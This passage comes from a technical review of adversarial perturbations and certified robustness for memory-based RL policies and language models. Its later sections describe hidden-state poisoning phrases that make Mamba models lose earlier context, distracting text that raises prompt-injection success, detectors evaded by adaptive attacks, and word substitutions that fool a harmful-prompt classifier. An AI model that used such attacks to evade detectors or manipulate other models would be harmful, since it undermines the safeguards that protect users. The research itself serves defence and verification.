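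G_t = Σ_a ‖∂Q(ŝ_n, a)/∂o_t‖₁

δ(t) = G_t / (G_0 + G_1 + … + G_n)

Here n is the last step, ŝ_n is the memory's output at that step, and the norm sums the absolute effects of all pixels in o_t. δ(t) is observation t's share of the total sensitivity. The recall density averages δ over many trajectories, with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that trajectories of different lengths can be combined.

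For a memoryless policy, only the last observation contributes to the total. For the one-number memory h_t = a·h_{t-1} + x_t, G_t is proportional to a^(n−t). With 30 observations, the last ten account for 68% of the total when a = 0.9 and a third when a = 1.

In all the fully observable games, observations from the first two thirds of the episode had a substantial share. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. It persisted when they set the discount factor to 0, so that the network had to predict only the immediate reward. It also appeared with DQN, which learns from stored experience, and a similar effect appeared in the action probabilities of agents trained with PPO.

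The paper's appendix gives separate results for five of the architectures: the GRU, MinGRU, LRU, transformer and linear transformer. Old observations affected all five. Even in the best cases, which the paper illustrates with the LRU, much of the density lay on old observations.

Smearing is easy to learn because it does no harm on familiar episodes. Suppose an agent's position rises by 1 at every step and the correct value equals the current position x_t. The formula

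0.5·x_t + 0.5·(x_{t-1} + 1)

gives the same answer on every clean episode, so training has no reason to prefer x_t alone. But a false reading of x_{t-1} now changes the value at step t. On the other hand, an error in the current reading has only half its former effect. Wang and colleagues therefore considered the possibility that smearing makes agents more robust, because no single observation counts for much.

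Recall density can't settle this because it measures the relative sizes of a network's responses, not their absolute sizes. If the network's response to every image became 1,000 times weaker, its recall density would stay the same.

### Recurrent state contamination

Wang and colleagues added noise to one frame of a recorded trajectory and compared the later action scores with the original ones. They subtracted the average score of all actions at each step, because raising every score equally doesn't affect which action the policy chooses.

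One noisy frame could change the preferred action of an agent with an LRU. In the pole-balancing game, the noise could still change it 50 and 100 steps later. The researchers call this recurrent state contamination. They also found it in a PPO agent with a GRU, a PPO agent with an LRU and a DQN agent with a linear transformer.

The LRU result is notable because this type of memory normally contracts, multiplying each stored value by a learned factor of magnitude below 1 at every step. But a factor of 0.99 leaves 37% of an error after 100 steps, which can be enough to change a close decision.

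A noisy image might also disrupt the image encoder, the part of the network that turns each frame into numbers for the memory. To rule this out as the cause, the researchers shuffled the first few observations of a trajectory instead of adding noise. The encoder processes each frame separately, so shuffling changes only the order of its outputs, and any change in a later decision must come from the memory. Shuffling changed later decisions in BattleShip and MineSweeper with an LRU, and in the pole-balancing game with a transformer.

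These experiments show that one noisy frame can change a later action, but the paper presents only individual examples and doesn't report how often this happens. It also focuses on fully observable games, where old frames should have no influence. Tests on the partially observable versions gave similar results, but in those games a changed decision can be correct. For example, if only the first frame shows where the treasure is, the agent should respond to a change in that frame.

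The results don't give a perturbation budget either. The noise is random rather than worst-case, and it produces images unlike any the agent saw in training. These changes may be far larger than the budgets that certificates cover.

A changed action on a recording may also leave the reward unchanged, because a running agent might correct itself after the next observations. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey from October 2026, recommends reporting an attack by the furthest effect demonstrated. The effects it lists are, in order, a change inside the model, in the plan, in the action and in the outcome. By that standard, the furthest effect demonstrated in the contamination experiments is a changed action.

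In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), researchers measured the effect of damaged memory in closed loop by resetting a recurrent policy's hidden state in the middle of a trial. Immediately afterwards, the hand took much longer to make its next moves. However, a reset erases everything the agent has learned during the trial, while a false observation leaves most of the memory in place and adds an error to it.

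### Errors that fade in trained policies

Memory doesn't always preserve an error. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeat the same maze or video game many times and keep their memory between attempts. Once an agent has learned the task, its hidden state follows nearly the same loop in every attempt. When the researchers gave the hidden state a small random push, it usually returned to the loop. This happened with plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a more recent recurrent design.

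They also compared pairs of runs that started almost identically. If d_k is the distance between the two runs after k steps, counting both the environment's state and the hidden state, their measure is approximately

λ = (1/K)·[log(d_1/d_0) + log(d_2/d_1) + … + log(d_K/d_{K−1})]

With K = 1,000, λ was typically negative for trained policies, meaning that the runs came together, and positive for untrained networks.

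A perturbation can have a large temporary effect even when λ is negative, because the intermediate distances cancel in the sum, leaving (1/K)·log(d_K/d_0). If λ is −0.005 over 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the initial difference remains at the end, but the difference could have been a hundred times its original size at step 50 and changed several actions. In Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving objects, the hidden state took much longer to settle after a perturbation.

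Another of their experiments suggests what a larger error could do. They started copies of a GRU policy from 100,000 random hidden states and fed each copy the same repeating sequence of recorded observations. The copies settled into many different loops, most of which produced wrong actions. The memory therefore contracts near the correct loop but not globally, like the neuron with two resting points in the T-maze example.

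Li and colleagues did not test whether a perturbed observation could push the memory into one of the wrong loops. Even if it did, the memory might not stay there when the policy's actions affect what it observes next, because wrong actions would change the observations that sustain the loop.

### The timing of an attack

Early research on attack timing looked for moments when a wrong action would do immediate harm. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduced an attack that perturbs an observation only when the agent strongly prefers one action over the others. In a Pong example, a small perturbation at step 84 makes the agent move the wrong way and miss the ball. A perturbation at step 25, when the agent has no strong preference, does not affect the reward.

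*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this rule considers only the current step. The rule would give no special importance to the signal in the T-maze.

In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) describe an attacker that watches an agent play and trains a separate network to predict its future actions. The attacker then perturbs only the current frame to change a particular later action. The researchers call this a time-bomb attack and report a high probability of success. The delay doesn't have to come from the agent's memory, since the altered frame could also change an earlier action and therefore the course of the game.

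They also found that crafted perturbations often lowered game scores only slightly more than random noise. An experiment on delayed effects therefore needs to compare crafted perturbations with random noise of the same size.

The ARB4WM tests on Dreamer agents include that comparison. Zhang and colleagues varied which frames they attacked in four simulated control tasks. The table shows the average score, out of a maximum of 1, of two of the agents over attack sizes from 0 to 0.12. The targeted columns average five kinds of attack.

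| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer, targeted | R2-Dreamer, random noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, targeted | Dreamer-InfoNCE, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Second half | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

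Early attacks do more damage than late ones, but the effect of frequency is more striking. Attacking every fourth frame instead of every second one halves the number of attacks but cuts the damage beyond that of random noise by much more, from 0.18 to 0.02 for R2-Dreamer and from 0.22 to 0.05 for Dreamer-InfoNCE. If each attack did separate damage, the total would only halve, so attacks that are close together must reinforce one another. A few clean frames in between seem to undo most of the harm. Because the tests ran in closed loop, the damage could build up in the agent's memory or in the robot's motion.

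### Planners and language models

Wang and colleagues did not test language models or agents that plan with a learned model of the world. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) provides some evidence on planners, from an experiment that altered the observation history given to a world-model planner while the robot's physical state stayed the same. Replacing an earlier observation changed the planner's top-ranked action in 22 of 50 tasks.

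A separate test started from a history with outdated observations and restored only the latest one. The planner's decision moved closer to the clean decision in 7 of 10 cases, but the median distance to the clean decision fell by only 17% for the first action and 23% for the whole planned sequence. The test doesn't show whether the robot would recover over the following steps.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses a related design for language-model agents in closed loop. At a chosen point in a task, the software around the model replaces one observation with outdated information or removes its content, while the environment stays unchanged. After a set number of further actions, one copy of the run continues as before, while another either receives a fresh observation or reconsiders the plan using only what is in the context. Comparing the two copies shows whether the recovery step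 rescued the task or made it worse.

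## Perturbations in attention windows and long contexts

A transformer policy keeps its recent observations as separate entries in a window and uses attention to look them up, whereas a recurrent network combines all its observations into one hidden state. A perturbed observation stays in the transformer's window unchanged until the window moves past it.

### A window of 50 steps

Suppose an adversary adds 0.1 to a single observation. The table shows how much of that error remains in the memory h_t = 0.9·h_{t-1} + x_t and in a window of 50 observations.

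| Steps since the false observation | Recurrent memory | Window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| 49 | 0.0006 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0 |

The stored error's effect on the action depends on attention. The agent computes a query from its current observation, and a key and a value from each stored one. It scores each stored observation by multiplying the query and the key entry by entry and adding the products. The softmax function divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

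Because the agent recalculates its attention weights at every step, an old error can affect the output more at later steps. If all 50 entries in the window have equal weight, an error of 0.1 in one value moves the output by 0.002. If the query 40 steps later matches that entry and its weight rises to 0.9, the same error moves the output by 0.09.

Separate storage also protects true information. Suppose the signal at the start of a T-maze has an attention score 6 higher than each of the other 49 entries. Its weight is then e⁶/(e⁶ + 49), or 0.89. An adversary can change the query by perturbing the current observation, which might reduce the difference from 6 to 2 and the weight to 0.13. But the stored signal hasn't changed, so the next clean query gives it a weight of 0.89 again. If a recurrent network overwrites the signal, later observations in the corridor can't restore it.

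### Effects that outlast the window

A false observation can still affect the agent after leaving the window, for example through stored results. A transformer usually has several attention layers, and it can save computation by keeping each layer's earlier results. If the window holds 50 observations, a stored result from 49 steps ago may depend on an observation from 49 steps before that. With four layers, an observation can therefore influence actions up to 4 × 49 = 196 steps later. An agent that recalculates everything from the 50 observations in its window avoids this.

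The agent's own actions can make the error last much longer, because many transformer policies also store past actions in the window. Suppose an agent turns left whenever the window contains a left signal or an earlier left turn. A single false signal makes it turn left, and each turn then causes the next. The signal leaves the window after 50 steps, but the agent keeps turning left for the rest of the episode. As with any policy, the wrong turns also change the true state of the environment.

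When a verifier certifies a recorded run, it can keep the stored actions fixed until the first action it can't certify. After that, it has to let them vary too.

### Bounds on an attention layer

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for transformers. It extends linear bounds to attention:

1. Bound each number in the queries, keys and values by linear functions of the perturbed inputs.
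2. Enclose each product of a query number and a key number between two planes, and add up the products to bound the scores.
3. Enclose the exponential of each score between two lines, add these up, and bound the division by the total. This gives limits on the attention weights.
4. Enclose each product of a weight and a value between two planes, and add up the results.

For example, suppose a query number q lies between 1 and 3 and a key number k between 2 and 4. Since (q − 1)·(k − 2) can't be negative,

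q·k ≥ 2·q + k − 2

This plane is exact wherever q = 1 or k = 2, but at q = 3 and k = 4 it gives 8 instead of 12. Another valid lower bound, 4·q + 3·k − 12, is exact at q = 3 and k = 4 but gives −2 instead of 2 at q = 1 and k = 2. The 2020 verifier always uses the first kind of plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) averages the two with a separate weight for each product and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the certified margin, much as Prover does for LSTM gates.

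The softmax adds more slack if the verifier bounds each attention weight separately. Suppose 50 scores are equal and each can move by 1 in either direction. Any one weight can then reach 0.13, so the 50 upper bounds sum to about 6.6, although the actual weights always sum to 1. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) introduced tighter bounds, which certified more test images than the earlier linear ones in small attention networks.

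But the products are the main reason exact certification is hard. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard when the query and the keys can both vary, even with only two entries. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with its size. When the query is fixed, finding the exact worst case takes only polynomial time. This result could apply to a policy's first attention layer if the adversary perturbed only past observations. In later layers, the query also depends on what the earlier layers read from the window.

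For the harder case, Ataei gives a bound whose error shrinks with the square of the perturbation, so halving the perturbation cuts the error to about a quarter. On GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, this bound was tighter than standard linear bounds for every attention head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The bound covers one head at a time, not the whole network.

### One perturbed word or the whole history

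Shi and colleagues tested their verifier on transformers that classify business reviews as positive or negative. They looked for the largest change to a word's encoding that provably leaves the label the same. The table gives averages over 10 reviews, with sizes measured by the Euclidean norm.

| Transformer layers | Intervals, one word | Linear bounds, one word | Linear bounds, two words | Nearest single word that changes the label |
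|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.483 | 0.290 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.149 | 0.078 | 1.103 |
| 3 | below 0.000000001 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 1.090 |

The last column gives an upper limit on what any verifier could certify for one perturbed word. The linear bounds reach about half of that limit with one layer, but only about 7% with three layers. The reviews had at most 32 words in the one-word tests and 16 in the two-word tests.

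Liu and colleagues tested transformers with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compressed language model with four. On six-layer models, their method certified robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method could. They still perturbed only one word at a time, and they describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

A whole-history certificate has to let every entry vary, which makes the bounds looser. If each of 50 entries can attend to itself and to earlier entries, one attention head computes 1,275 scores per layer. When only one observation is uncertain, only one score in the first layer multiplies an uncertain query by an uncertain key, but when all the observations are uncertain, all 1,275 do. In a head of width 64, each score is a sum of 64 products, so the verifier has to bound 81,600 products, not counting those of attention weights and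 values. An LSTM with 64 units has 9,600 products to bound over the same 50 steps.

The computation also grows, because tracing bounds backwards through every pair of positions takes work proportional to the square of the sequence length. Shi and colleagues avoid this by writing each attention output as a function of the perturbed entries only. On small models with one perturbed word, this cut the time from at least 140 seconds to about 25, with almost the same bounds. With 50 perturbed observations, each function would have to include all 50, and most of the saving would disappear.

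*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that methods that propagate sets of values have not scaled to large pretrained models, even for a network's outputs. For models of that size, it certifies which entries an attention head focuses on when the input changes slightly, but this narrower property doesn't prove anything about the policy's action.

### Certificates for transformer policies

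A limited search found no whole-history certificate for a transformer policy, and no test of policy smoothing on one.

Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, certify a transformer in closed loop, but only with unperturbed observations. Their policy reads a window of recent states and controls many different linear systems without being given their equations. They ran test episodes on 28 systems and compared the cost with the lowest possible cost, which has an exact formula for such systems. With 95% confidence for each system, a new episode has a less than 3.1% chance of exceeding the certified extra cost. For 20 of the systems, that extra cost is less than 10%.

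These figures describe random starts and random variations of the systems, not a worst case. The policy also receives exact measurements of the complete state. Another part of the theory could extend to an observation adversary. To prove that a system never leaves a given region, Bin Mohaya and colleagues use only limits on the size of the network's output and of the optimal action. Both limits would still hold with false readings, as long as the readings stayed within the assumed range. But the proof doesn't assume that the network chooses good actions, so it works only where the system would stay in the region even under the worst output within the limit.

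Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, do allow for false observations. They certify whole episodes for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The attacker can show anything inside one patch of the image, up to a maximum size. At each decision, the defence works as follows:

1. Cover part of the image with each of K masks in turn. The masks are placed so that at least one hides any allowed patch completely.
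2. Compute the policy's action for each masked image. Then add every possible second mask and compute the action again.
3. Accept an action if no second mask changes it by more than a tolerance measured on episodes without an attack.

One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so the accepted action is close to one that the attacker couldn't influence. If every decision passes, the guarantee covers the whole episode. It applies to the images the robot receives, so it still holds when an attack changes the robot's path. To prove that the robot completes its task, Lu and colleagues must also assume that an episode of such actions succeeds.

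The policy reads only the current images and the robot's own position, so the method doesn't have to handle memory. If the policy read a window of frames, a patch that moved between frames could need a different mask in each one. A direct extension with 36 masks and 4 frames would have to try 36⁴ ≈ 1.7 million combinations instead of 36.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) certify a model's response by sorting possible responses into classes, such as the commands of a service robot, and then adding noise and sampling. The certificate covers one response but not the observations that follow it. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports only experimental gains from its training method, of 12.6 and 10.4 percentage points on two robot models across 17 kinds of perturbation.

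The word "robust" has other meanings in research on decision transformers. These policies take the history and a target for the total future reward, and choose actions that led to similar rewards in recorded episodes. In a game, a recorded reward may be high only because the opponent played badly. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) therefore trains on the reward that would remain against a strong opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) addresses games that involve chance. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) addresses errors in the training data. None of the three certifies policies against false observations.

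### Forgetting that depends on the input

State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent, but they let each input set the rate of forgetting. A version with one number in memory is

h_t = e^(−Δ_t)·h_{t-1} + (1 − e^(−Δ_t))·x_t

where the network calculates Δ_t, which is always positive, from x_t. With Δ_t = 0.01, the memory keeps 99% of its old value and hardly reacts to the input. With Δ_t = 3, it keeps only 5%. A trained network can therefore skip unimportant inputs and make room for important ones.

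Two copies that receive the same inputs still approach each other, but at no guaranteed rate, because Δ_t can be very close to 0. The bigger change is that false inputs can now erase the memory. Three inputs with Δ_t = 3 leave only about 0.01% of its old contents, whereas with a fixed forgetting rate a false input adds an error and the old contents fade as usual.

Small perturbations can have a similar effect over time. Mamba calculates Δ_t as log(1 + e^z), where z is a weighted sum of the input plus a constant. If clean inputs give Δ_t = 0.01 and the adversary raises z by 1 at every step, Δ_t rises to 0.027, and after 100 steps the memory keeps 7% of an old signal instead of 37%.

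Forgetting protects an agent against old errors, but it also lets a new input erase true information. A proof that errors fade quickly doesn't bound the damage from this erasure.

### Erased memory in language models

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester showed in January 2026 that short pieces of text can make Mamba-based language models lose information from earlier in their input (*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*). In the main test, they gave a model the abstract of a scientific paper, then one of seven short phrases, then six unrelated abstracts, and asked it true-or-false questions about the first abstract. A score of 0 means no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect.

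| Model | Type of memory | Without a phrase | Lowest score with a phrase | Highest score with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 0.242 | 0.017 | 0.200 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Attention | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Attention | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Both | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Both | 0.892 | 0.683 | 1.000 |

(The Nemotron test also included a reminder to focus on the first abstract.)

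Mamba's score fell by 62% on average, and five of the seven phrases had a statistically significant effect. The comparison with attention models is less clear. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but it scored too low to show much of a drop. SmolLM3's score was high enough to show a large drop and didn't fall, but unlike Mamba, SmolLM3 had extra training to follow instructions.

Measurements inside Mamba give more direct evidence. After the model read a six-token text found by random search, the memory in the first of its many blocks was almost the same whether or not an abstract came before the text (the cosine similarity was 0.997, where 1 means the vectors point the same way). But most texts optimised for this effect lowered the scores less than the plain phrases did, so erasing the first block's memory isn't enough to cause the full drop in scores.

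Both hybrid models also have attention layers, which can look up the original text after the recurrent layers have lost it. This may explain why the plain phrases didn't harm Jamba. However, a search for stronger attacks found one text, containing a special control token, that reduced Jamba's score to 0. The same text also reduced the score of Pythia, a pure transformer, to 0, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that pure transformers don't collapse in this way. So the attack doesn't show a weakness specific to recurrent memory.

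In a second test, an attacker hid an instruction in the text the model was reading. Putting before the instruction distracting text similar to the erasing phrases raised the attack's success rate on Jamba from 0.490 to 0.743. The rate rose from 0.403 to 0.510 on a Llama transformer with 8 billion parameters and fell from 0.272 to 0.165 on one with 70 billion.

Le Mercier and colleagues attribute Jamba's larger increase to its recurrent layers. However, a fake answer to the original task, which was part of the distracting text, raised the success rate by about 46% on both Jamba and the larger Llama. Llama has no recurrent memory, so a fake answer can also work without erasing it.

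### Detecting an erased memory

Two defences followed in March. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) runs the text through a Mamba model, looks for unusual activity inside it, and uses a separate classifier to label each token as harmless or malicious. In tests on 2,483 CVs, with and without inserted phrases, it identified affected documents with an F1 score of 99.3%. An F1 score falls if a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. On phrases with a structure absent from its training data, the average score was 91.6%. These are test results, so they don't rule out a phrase that escapes detection.

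*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors how much of the hidden state can survive each token. In a small Mamba model, the largest surviving fraction averaged 0.98 on ordinary prompts and 0.32 under attack, while accuracy fell from 72.3% to 19.8%. If the fraction stayed at 0.98, up to 90% of the old state would remain after five tokens, compared with up to 0.3% at 0.32.

A detector that used all 24 layers had an F1 score of 0.961, which fell to 0.842 when the attacker knew how the detector worked. A simpler detector that used one layer raised false alarms on 67% to 72% of harmless texts.

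Bonetto also proves that the monitor catches every attack that seriously damages memory, but the proof assumes that every such attack pushes the surviving fraction below the alarm threshold. The paper calls this an empirical assumption. Attacks adapted to the one-layer detector had an average surviving fraction of 0.910, slightly above the 0.894 for harmless text. If those attacks still seriously damage memory, the assumption is false.

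An experiment that changed the fraction directly is also hard to interpret. Capping it at 0.99 in one layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 2%, but in another test the model was more than 80% accurate with fractions of 0.95 and above, so the cap may have damaged the network in some other way.

None of these results gives a perturbation budget for a control policy. The attacks insert whole phrases, whereas a sensor attacker with a small per-step budget can only shift each reading slightly. A limited search found no experiment that tried to erase a control policy's memory through its forgetting rate.

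### Certified bounds for a linear state-space model

If the forgetting rate doesn't depend on the input, a state-space model is linear and much easier to certify. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) tested this on a classifier that labels online comments as toxic or harmless. The classifier keeps 8 numbers in memory and reads up to 64 words. The adversary can change every number in each word's encoding by up to δ.

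The memory update multiplies the old state by a matrix A, and the memory contracts if the largest row sum of absolute weights in A is below 1. Thapliyal added a training penalty that applies when this row sum exceeds 1. The table shows the share of correctly classified comments that interval propagation could certify.

| δ | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
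| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

The penalty helps because it stops the bound from growing exponentially, not because it makes the policy forget quickly. The largest row sum was 0.999 with the penalty and 1.091 without it. Over 64 steps, the bound on accumulated error is therefore about 62 times the error added at each step with the penalty, and about 2,900 times without it. For a running sum, which forgets nothing, it is 64 times.

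Even with the penalty, the bounds are wide compared with the classifier's scores. At δ = 0.001, they allow the adversary to move the final score by 0.11 to 0.18 for most comments. Correctly classified toxic comments scored only 0.14 above the decision threshold on average, and just 11.8% of them could be certified. A change of 0.001 is also small in practice, since only the closest pairs of synonyms have encodings that similar.

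Thapliyal describes the bounds as exact and the row-sum condition as the exact limit of what can be certified. Neither is true of every linear network. Interval propagation is exact only when positive and negative contributions don't cancel. The rotating memory described earlier has a row sum of 1.27, yet its errors fade. For any linear network, a verifier can calculate the exact limit on the change in the final score by adding up the effect of each input number:

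δ · (‖C·B‖₁ + ‖C·A·B‖₁ + ‖C·A²·B‖₁ + … + ‖C·A^(T−1)·B‖₁)

Here B feeds the input into the memory, C turns the memory into a score, T is the number of steps, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If the score also uses the last input directly, the weights on that input are added to those in the first term. With 8 numbers in memory and 64 steps, this takes very little computation.

The certificates cover only this small classifier, not the larger state-space model that Thapliyal also trained to detect harmful prompts. Attackers who replaced words in the prompts fooled the larger model 93% of the time when they could see only its scores, and every time when they had access to its weights.
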